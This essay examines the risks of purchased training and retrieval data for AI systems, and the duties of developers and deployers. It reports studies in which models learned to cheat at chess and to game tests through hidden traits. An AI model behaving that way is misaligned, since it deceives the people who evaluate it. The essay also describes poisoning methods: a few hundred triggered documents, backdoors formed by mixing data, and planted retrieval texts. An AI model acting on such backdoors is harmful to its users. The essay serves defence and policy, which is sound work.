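Developers also buy ratings, in which a person chooses the better of two answers. These choices have no writing style for a detector to examine. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also corrupted some of the ratings used to train models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of them halved the reward signal, which developers use to steer a model towards preferred answers, but hardly changed the results of the standard accuracy test. A buyer that tries out ratings on a small model and looks only at that test could therefore miss a lot of bad work.

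### A few hundred poisoned documents

An attacker who poisons data may want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

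The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If the attack had required 0.1% of that data, the attacker would have had to supply about 260 million tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Fine-tuning is closer to the market for commissioned data. They point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom attackers could infiltrate, though nobody has studied closely how practical that would be.

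The backdoor in the study made models produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and more complicated behaviours may need more examples. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later safety training that commercial models receive. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Leading commercial models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and the number of examples needed may not stay constant at that size.

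Tracing a sample is almost useless against an attack of this size. If 250 of a million bought documents are poisoned, a buyer must read 11,982 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing one, which would take about 200 hours at a minute each. If the 250 were among 100 million documents, the buyer would have to read about 1.2 million. Software can examine every document and would probably notice gibberish, but it finds only the kinds of poison its designers expected. Ordinary tests of the finished model can also miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input.

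### Traits hidden in harmless data

Some harmful data contains nothing that a reader would object to. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data with no apparent connection to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment, in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains something other than numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then says cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passes when both models come from the same base model but not when their base models differ.

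Later work extended the finding from a harmless liking for cats to skills and bad behaviour. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in phrases, then had it answer unrelated questions. A student model trained on those answers improved at counting from 27.3% to 59.8% correct. In a similar trial, a student trained on the untouched model's answers did not improve. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess and then wrote lists of numbers. Students trained on the lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

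The chess result is less relevant to buyers because those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which a vendor wouldn't normally deliver. The letter-counting students learned from ordinary text, which is what a vendor of AI-written examples would sell.

Reading the text doesn't help a buyer detect that it will pass on a preference. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences as training data instead of numbers. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points in student models trained on unrelated sentences, and by 18.1 points when the sentences contradicted the preference.

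Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the standard instructions that the student model received. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its replies when it had the same instructions in training and testing, but in only 12.9% without them, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. A developer that trains whole models may therefore face much less risk, though one of the later studies did pass a trait to a small model that way, usually only temporarily.

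Testing bought data on its own before use can miss a behaviour that appears when the data is mixed with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model that always answered in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for users with other names or no name, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on twenty times as many of the teacher's lists, without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of replies.

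More worrying data gave similar results. Some examples showed a model gaming the test it was supposed to pass, after being instructed to do so. A student model trained only on these examples gave misaligned replies 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 20% of the training set was such examples and the rest was clean, the rate under that instruction rose to 15.7%, but it stayed at about 4.5% under an ordinary instruction.

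Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. In the poisoned lists, the task of continuing numbers and the name Michael always occur together, so the model can attach the trait to either, and the task is the easier choice. The trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, which involves no lists of numbers. Clean lists show the model that the task doesn't bring German with it, which leaves the name. Their formula for the share of the trait that reaches conversations with the trigger is:

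*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *N*))

Here *P* is the number of poisoned examples, *N* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is about 3% if there are no clean examples, about 76% if there are 100,000 closely matching ones, and still 3% if there are 100,000 unrelated ones.

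The experiments broadly fit this pattern. Clean examples of the same task had the strongest effect, and replacing all the clean lists with general instructions removed the German replies. There also had to be enough poisoned examples, about 500 in one of the models. The evidence comes from two small language models and an image classifier. Nearly all the language experiments used LoRA, and the researchers made the poisoned data themselves. Nobody has shown that it happens with data from a real vendor.

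If it does, a buyer could test each vendor's data separately, approve all of it, and still create a backdoor by combining it. Buying examples of the same task from several vendors creates the conditions Clarke and colleagues describe, and one vendor's standard greeting or layout could act as the trigger. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic also showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

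### Why the source matters more than the content

These results strengthen the case for knowing who or what produced the data. A trait that is invisible in the text may still be easy to see in the model that wrote it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that tracking provenance and testing the model that generated the data may work where filtering the content does not. A buyer that knows which model wrote its examples can test that model directly and check whether it shares a base with the buyer's own. If it doesn't, hidden traits are much less likely to pass, although evidence on transfer between different models is mixed. The ChatGPT text that Scale AI's contractors submitted was meant for Google's models, so wasted money was probably a bigger problem than hidden traits. A record of who supplied what also lets the buyer remove all of a malicious contributor's work, including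 the items that look innocent.

Researchers have had mixed success finding the responsible examples without knowing the source. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. They used three models and tested three animal preferences in each. In one model, removing the highest-scoring examples eliminated a preference for dogs but only partly removed one for elephants. In another, ranking whole examples hardly worked.

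The most effective method overall found the tokens on which differently trained versions of the teacher disagree. To use it, a buyer needs access to other versions of the teacher, which a vendor who won't name its model is unlikely to provide. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes another defence, by Narang and colleagues, for developers with several datasets for the same task. This defence compares models trained on the different datasets and can keep a trait from showing if only a minority of the datasets carry it. But it doesn't stop a model from learning the trait, and the buyer has to pay several vendors for the same work.

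A buyer who knows the source still needs to inspect the data, because the record of the source may be false. If a detector flags 40% of the answers that Calder says people wrote without AI tools, the buyer has good reason to doubt the rest of the data card. Tracing a sample back to its source also tests the record. Inspection also finds honest sellers' mistakes, such as placeholders, duplicates and wrong prices, which are probably much more common than poisoned data.

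Clarke and colleagues' results suggest testing the full mixture of data instead of each purchase alone. Before the main training run, a developer could fine-tune a small model on the mixture and prompt it with and without each vendor's distinctive features, such as a template or a tag. This test costs far less than retraining a large model, but it would miss a trigger that nobody thought to try. The developer could also remove or standardise those features before mixing the data, which Clarke and colleagues propose but have not tested.

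## Whether grounding needs different duties from training

A developer can test a mixture of data before training because the mixture stays fixed from then on. An index keeps changing after the deployer has checked it, and nobody knows in advance which of its records a question will bring up. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) points out that a company can list, license and audit a training set, but can't audit every page that an AI agent will read tomorrow. However, the deployer can correct an index at any time and see which records went into each answer. People who want separate duties for grounding argue both that an index is harder to check in advance and that it is easier to correct and trace.

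### What happens to a record on the way to an answer

Suppose a bank gives its staff an assistant that looks things up in the small-business file from Merrow Data, the invented broker. The file lists Aldous Joinery as insolvent, although a court dismissed the case against it months ago. An employee asks the assistant whether the firm is solvent.

| Step | What the software does | What happens to the record's source, date and licence |
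|---|---|---|
| Split | Cuts each document into passages | Lost if they appear only at the top of the document and the software doesn't copy them to each passage |
| Index | Turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores it | Kept if the index has fields for them |
| Search | Finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's | Still there, but an ordinary search ignores them |
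| Pass to the model | Puts the best passages into the prompt with the question | Lost if the prompt contains only the text |
| Answer | The model writes a reply, sometimes with citations | The employee sees only what the deployer chooses to display, which seldom includes the licence |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends storing each passage's date and authorship, then giving the model the source and date along with the text. In the experiment in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), however, the model received only the text, although the index stored each passage's source. The researchers were comparing ways to split documents and didn't need the sources. If a bank copied this design, its model couldn't tell a 2019 record from a 2026 one.

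*ContextNest* (2026) points out that the basic design of retrieval includes no way to track who wrote a document, detect changes made after indexing or record which version was used for an answer, so companies have to add these functions themselves. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell retrieval tools that return sources or citations, but none provides cryptographic proof of where the documents came from, and the model generates the citations. A citation is therefore more reliable as a guide to where to look than as evidence of where the answer came from.

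If the record of a licence's terms is lost, a deployer can end up training on text it was allowed only to retrieve. Lorica describes an academic publisher that lets AI research products retrieve some of its books but withholds the right to train on them. If a deployer licensed those books and later trained a model on its own logs of questions and answers, the logs would contain text from the books, and without a licence field the deployer might not notice.

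### How long a correction takes

Suppose Merrow corrects the Aldous record on day 0. The bank's index copies Merrow's file once a week, and the assistant keeps each answer for two days for reuse. In the worst case, the index was refreshed just before the correction, so the old record stays until the next refresh on day 7. An employee who asks just before then gets the old answer, and the assistant can repeat it to others until day 9.

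| Arrangement | Longest time the old record can reach users |
|---|---|
| Weekly refresh, answers kept for two days | 9 days |
| Weekly refresh, stored answers deleted at each refresh | 7 days |
| Daily refresh, answers kept for two days | 3 days |
| Merrow gets the record from another broker once every 30 days; weekly refresh, answers kept for two days | 39 days after the other broker corrects it |
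| A model trained on the record, with a new model every year | 15 months |

The last row assumes that the developer freezes its training data once a year and releases the model three months later. If the correction comes just after the freeze, the model released in month 3 still contains the old record, and it stays in use until its successor arrives in month 15. The correction therefore takes 15 months to reach users, about 50 times as long as the nine days. The successor may repeat the error too, if other websites copied the old record. If the developer published the model for anyone to download, the developer can't recall the copies.

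The bank could cut its nine days to almost nothing. *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (2026) describes a test in which software checked an older database for changes every two seconds. New records reached the index in 0.9 seconds on average and about two seconds at most. The test used only 43 documents, and a vendor may not allow constant checking, but the result suggests that a weekly refresh is usually a choice about cost. One of the 40 test records reached the index but ranked twelfth in the search, so it would not have been among the ten results given to the model.

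Stored answers need their own rule. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) treats a stored answer as stale if any page behind it has changed, and reuses an answer only when the estimated chance that it is stale is low enough. For licensed data, the bank could do better by deleting every stored answer that used a record when the vendor corrects that record. It should also count the two days from when the assistant wrote the answer, because a popular wrong answer may never expire if the clock restarts each time someone asks.

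### Old records that outlast their corrections

If a refresh adds a corrected record without deleting the old one, both stay in the index, and an ordinary search can't identify the current one. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of a note that a service runs on port 8000 and a later note that it runs on port 8080. Both match a question about the port almost equally well. In the paper's tests, the best similarity cut-off for separating corrections from repetitions was right in only 67% of the cases it picked out.

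Adding a date to each record helps less than one would expect. In the experiments in *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), outdated documents led models to abandon answers they had gotten right without any documents. Showing the models the documents' dates changed little. Once the researchers stated explicitly when the information stopped applying, large models used it almost perfectly.

A vendor that sends only a publication date therefore leaves out the most important information for grounding, which is when each fact is valid. *NuggetIndex* (2026) describes an index that stores single facts with their periods of validity, so the software can drop expired facts before the model processes them. Building it for one test collection cost $1.32 in model fees. But the software has to work out the periods from the text, while the vendor often knows them already. A buyer could reasonably ask the seller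 for an expiry field, and the deployer would be responsible for keeping the field and acting on it.

### The case for checks at the moment of answering

Supporters of a separate duty want deployers to keep a source and date with every record and show them to the user. They also want the system to compare sources, decline to answer when they conflict, accept corrections, and log which records it used for each answer. They argue mainly that only the deployer sees the question and the records together. Merrow doesn't know that a bank employee is deciding on a loan, and a check on the file at purchase can't reveal that two records in the index conflict about Aldous.

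They also point to AI agents, which can act on what they retrieve. Lorica describes documentation on more than 100 websites that led coding agents to install software whose owner nobody could identify. No check at purchase would have helped, because the agents found the pages while working.

Retrieval is also easy to attack. In 2024, Wei Zou and colleagues showed that an attack called PoisonedRAG could make a system give the attacker's answer about 90% of the time by planting five texts per question in a database of millions. These texts affect only the questions they were written for, whereas the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor through training affected every user who typed the trigger. But an attacker needs far fewer texts for retrieval, and they work as soon as they are indexed.

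One defence is to rank records by the reliability of their source as well as by how well they match the question. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests the simplest version, which multiplies the two scores. Suppose Merrow's record scores 0.90 for its match to the question and the official company register's scores 0.80. If the bank gives Merrow a reliability of 0.6 and the register 0.9, the combined scores are 0.54 and 0.72, and the register comes first. The reliability scores are hard to choose. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that adjusts them using feedback from users, raising the scores of sources that contribute to correct answers. That works when users can recognise a wrong answer. An employee who asks about Aldous because he doesn't know whether it is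 solvent can't give useful feedback, and an attacker could send false feedback.

Weights also apply to a whole source, so they make a reputable source's rare errors more influential. In 2024, Chong Xiang and colleagues proposed a different defence, in which the model answers from each passage separately and software combines the answers. If an attacker planted two of ten passages, the false answer would get two votes and the correct answer could get up to eight. This protects well-documented facts better than obscure ones, because there may be only one genuine record about a small joinery firm. Sources that copy from one another also don't give independent votes. The two property brokers, for example, usually shared the same wrong prices.

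When sources conflict, the system can decline to answer. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) observes that many retrieval systems are built to reply every time, even when the search has found little of use. Whether to decline depends on the cost of an error and the cost of finding the answer another way. If a wrong answer about solvency costs the bank $500 on average, and an employee can look up the official register for $10, the assistant should decline whenever the chance of error is above 2%.

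### Tracing a wrong answer to its record

Because grounding keeps the records separate, an investigator can often find the one that caused a wrong answer. The simplest method is to remove each retrieved record in turn and ask the question again. If the answer changes only when Merrow's record is missing, that record is probably the cause. This fails if two vendors supplied the same false record, since removing either one leaves the other.

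Researchers have developed better methods, mainly to find planted texts. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the first, which starts when a user reports a wrong answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) introduces RAGOrigin, which also tries to distinguish errors caused by poisoned texts from errors the model would have made anyway. RAGOrigin still worked when the wrong answer was partly correct. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) looks for the exact characters responsible, using only the logged question, passages and answer. These studies tested deliberate attacks, but a vendor's honest mistake should be traceable in much the same way.

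An investigation is easier if the deployer kept a log. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the user's question, the retrieved passages and their source documents, the instructions placed around those passages and the model's settings. Without a log, an investigator has to rerun the question on an index that may have changed since. *Who Taught the Lie?* includes that situation in its tests.

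When Merrow corrects the Aldous record, the bank can also use the log to find every answer that used the record and tell the employees who received them. US credit reporting law similarly gives people a right to learn who obtained a report on them. But the log also records what each employee asked, so the bank needs rules on who can read it and how long to keep it.

### The case for relying on a reputable source

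Opponents of these duties argue that a deployer that licenses a respected database has already paid for its contents to be checked. A hospital can't reassess every dose in a drug reference written by specialists, and a regulator that expects it to is asking a less expert party to correct the specialists.

US libel law offers some support. Since a Florida case in 1933, many state courts have accepted the wire service defence, which protects a newspaper that reprints a false story from a reputable news agency. The defence applies only if the newspaper did not know the story was false, nothing in the story should have warned it, and it printed the story without substantial change. A deployer that displays a licensed record word for word is in a similar position, but a language model usually rewrites what it retrieves, which can introduce new errors.

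Comparing sources can also do harm. Suppose a licensed database is right about 99% of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a firm is solvent, and the deployer compares it with a second source that is right about 90% and makes its errors independently. The two will disagree on about 108 of every 1,000 questions, and the licensed database will be right in 99 of those cases and wrong in nine. An assistant that declines to answer whenever the sources conflict would withhold 11 correct answers for each error it prevents.

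The bank should still decline in those cases, because the licensed answer has a 9 in 108 chance of being wrong, or about 8%, well above the bank's 2% threshold. A sales assistant whose errors might cost $50 would have a 20% threshold, so it should answer. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject a rule that every system must decline whenever sources conflict, but not a rule that depends on the stakes. A deployer could also buy a better second source, though this raises its costs and helps established vendors.

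Vendors' promises give opponents less support than they need. Thomson Reuters markets its assistant CoCounsel Legal as "Fiduciary-Grade AI" that grounds answers in Westlaw and cites sources the lawyer can open. It adds that the lawyer keeps control of the final decision. The company is promising that users can check the answers, but it leaves the checking to them. In finance, the trade publication A-Team Insight quotes a seller of news-sentiment feeds who describes its datasets as "production-ready, thoroughly validated". Validation there means that a signal should behave in live use as it did in tests on past data.

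Other sellers promise only access. Lorica describes a closed test of a system that quotes AI crawlers a price for each page, which settles permission and payment but not whether the page is true. Contracts for feeds are seldom public, so outsiders can't tell whether phrases like "thoroughly validated" also appear as warranties. A deployer that wants to rely on its vendor should ask for such warranties in the contract, along with a deadline for sending corrections.

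### Sound sources and wrong answers

Legal research tools are the best test of the argument for relying on a reputable source, because statutes and court opinions are among the most authoritative texts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) summarises the earliest well-known test of commercial tools, which found invented or unsupported claims in 17% to 33% of answers, including answers from tools that vendors had marketed as free of them. Those results are old, but later ones raise the same concern.

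In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (March 2026) tested survey tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. They took the reference answers from a compilation that US Department of Labor attorneys spend more than six months preparing.

| System | Share of answers that matched the official compilation |
|---|---|
| Answering yes every time | 50% |
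| Westlaw AI | 58% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% |
| The researchers' own tool, STARA | 83% |

Westlaw's tool usually found real laws but misread them. On whether states may deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment payments, it wrongly named 20 states, often because it mistook laws on child-support deductions for laws on food-stamp deductions. Lexis+ AI had the same licensed text both times, but it changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

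Afane and colleagues had an interest in the success of their own tool, STARA, and Westlaw's 300-character limit forced them to shorten the background information for each question. They also found that the official compilation had missed 135 provisions that STARA identified, and counting these raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. They didn't correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, though a check of 47 apparent Westlaw errors found only five that were actually right. Some of STARA's mistakes came from expired law. For example, it cited a Michigan formula for weekly benefits that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000 but is still printed in the state's code.

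A deployer's design choices can matter as much as the source. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, gave eight systems 317 questions about the EU's data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence didn't support. When GPT-5 answered from the data protection law, the share was 20% with keyword search and 36% with search by meaning. Most of the faulty answers had only one unsupported claim, and models newer than GPT-5 may do better.

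Licensed databases seem to improve citations. LawNext (2025) reports on a test by the company Vals AI in which three legal tools and ChatGPT answered 210 research questions. The legal tools scored 79% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT 80%, while lawyers working without AI scored 71%. The legal tools averaged 76% for the quality of the sources they cited, and ChatGPT 70%. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part.

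A better citation still has to support the claim attached to it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real case can be cited for a point it doesn't establish, perhaps because it comes from the wrong state or date. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a US federal court examined filings by someone who admitted using legal points from Westlaw's AI without checking them. It adds that one public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI fabrications, 1,264 of them from 2026. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most such cases involve people representing themselves. California's bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, which would put a duty on the user as well.

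The medical evidence is more disputed. OpenEvidence is an assistant that answers doctors' questions from medical literature, some of it licensed from journals. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared its answers with those of three general models, without knowing which was which. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer 25 percentage points more often than its rival's. Its lead was largest on the quality of sources, at 39 points. But the 620 main questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, the company ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the doctors it emailed completed it. The study also measured preferences rather than error rates.

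A study by researchers at NYU Langone found the reverse. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, general models beat both OpenEvidence and UpToDate, a reference service that many hospitals use. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, but they stand by their results. Their test with real clinical questions used only 12 physicians, so neither study settles which tool is better.

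A source can also be more reliable in one place than in another. In *Promise or Precaution*, the eleven clinicians who wrote the study, working in six countries, rated about 88% of OpenEvidence searches as completely or almost entirely accurate, but searches from the United States matched treatment guidelines better than those from elsewhere.

The legal results suggest that the quality of the source determines which duty matters more. Suppose 1,000 answers each rest on one record, and the assistant misreports 10% of the correct records. If 1% of the records are wrong, about 10 answers fail because of the data and 99 because of the assistant. Perfecting the data would cut the total only from 109 to 100, about 8%. If 20% of the records are wrong, as roughly one in five of Experian's ages for white voters were, 200 answers fail because of the data and 80 because of the assistant. A deployer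 with an excellent licence should therefore focus on how the model uses the text, while one that buys broker files should start with the quality of the files.

### Correcting what a model has learned

None of these remedies carries over easily to training. Loschelder (2026), a German law firm, explains that the rights to see, correct or delete personal data are hard to apply to a language model because it holds information as statistical patterns. This difficulty doesn't legally excuse developers. The DSK, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, announced separate guidance on retrieval in *Datenschutzkonferenz veröffentlicht Orientierungshilfe zu KI-Systemen mit Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025). The guidance examines how far adding retrieval changes the assessment of a system whose model may have been trained unlawfully.

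To correct an error in a model, a developer would first want to know which data caused it. The data attribution methods Weckbecker and colleagues tested for this worked in some models and hardly at all in others. Even a perfect method might identify hundreds of copies of the same false statement.

The developer then has to remove the bad record's effect on the model. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts and training a separate model on each. With 20 parts, the developer retrains only the model trained on the bad record, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious drawback for a language model.

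Other methods, called unlearning, adjust a finished model until it stops producing the unwanted information. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several in 2024. Models treated with methods meant to preserve their other abilities kept about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after they were compressed to save memory, a routine step before release. Newer methods may do better, but a developer who relies on unlearning has to test the model again after every later change.

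Grounding may be the most practical way to correct a trained model. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, models almost always followed up-to-date documents, so a system that retrieves the corrected Aldous record will usually give the right answer even if its model learned the wrong one. The developer can also block a particular false statement from the output. That may be enough for someone who complains about a chatbot's false claims, as Robby Starbuck did to Google. Neither remedy helps people who run the model without the index or the filter.

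This only partly weakens the argument for a single duty. Checks on origin, permission and tampering make sense before data is used for either training or grounding. A developer has to do most of its checking before training, because correcting the model later may be too expensive, whereas it is fair to ask a deployer to keep correcting its data. A deployer that uses another company's model can't correct what the model learned, but it can make sure that its own index doesn't contradict the current record.

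### Evidence that would settle it

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that studies of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks, so their results can't simply be combined. A better test would start with one licensed database and about 1,400 questions with expert-confirmed answers, enough to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 7% one. Researchers would then copy the database and alter some of the copy's records realistically, adding expired facts, honest mistakes and planted text.

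They would put the questions to four versions of the same assistant. The first would have no special checks, the second would show sources and expiry dates, the third would compare a second source and decline to answer when the two conflicted, and the fourth would do both. For each version they would count the wrong answers from sound records, the wrong answers from altered records and the correct answers withheld, and record the cost per answer. They could also train a small model on the altered copy, try to remove the false records, and compare it with a model trained on the original.

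If the assistant without checks did almost as well as the others on the sound database, deployers could reasonably rely on a reputable licence. If the checks stopped most errors from altered records and withheld few correct answers, a duty to run them would impose little burden. If the checks withheld many correct answers, the duty should cover only high-stakes uses.

A correction drill would test how long real products take to reflect corrections. A vendor would correct 50 seeded records on an unannounced date, and researchers would ask every product built on its feed the same questions each day until the answers changed. If products took weeks to absorb corrections that could reach an index in seconds, lawmakers would have good reason to set a deadline for applying them.
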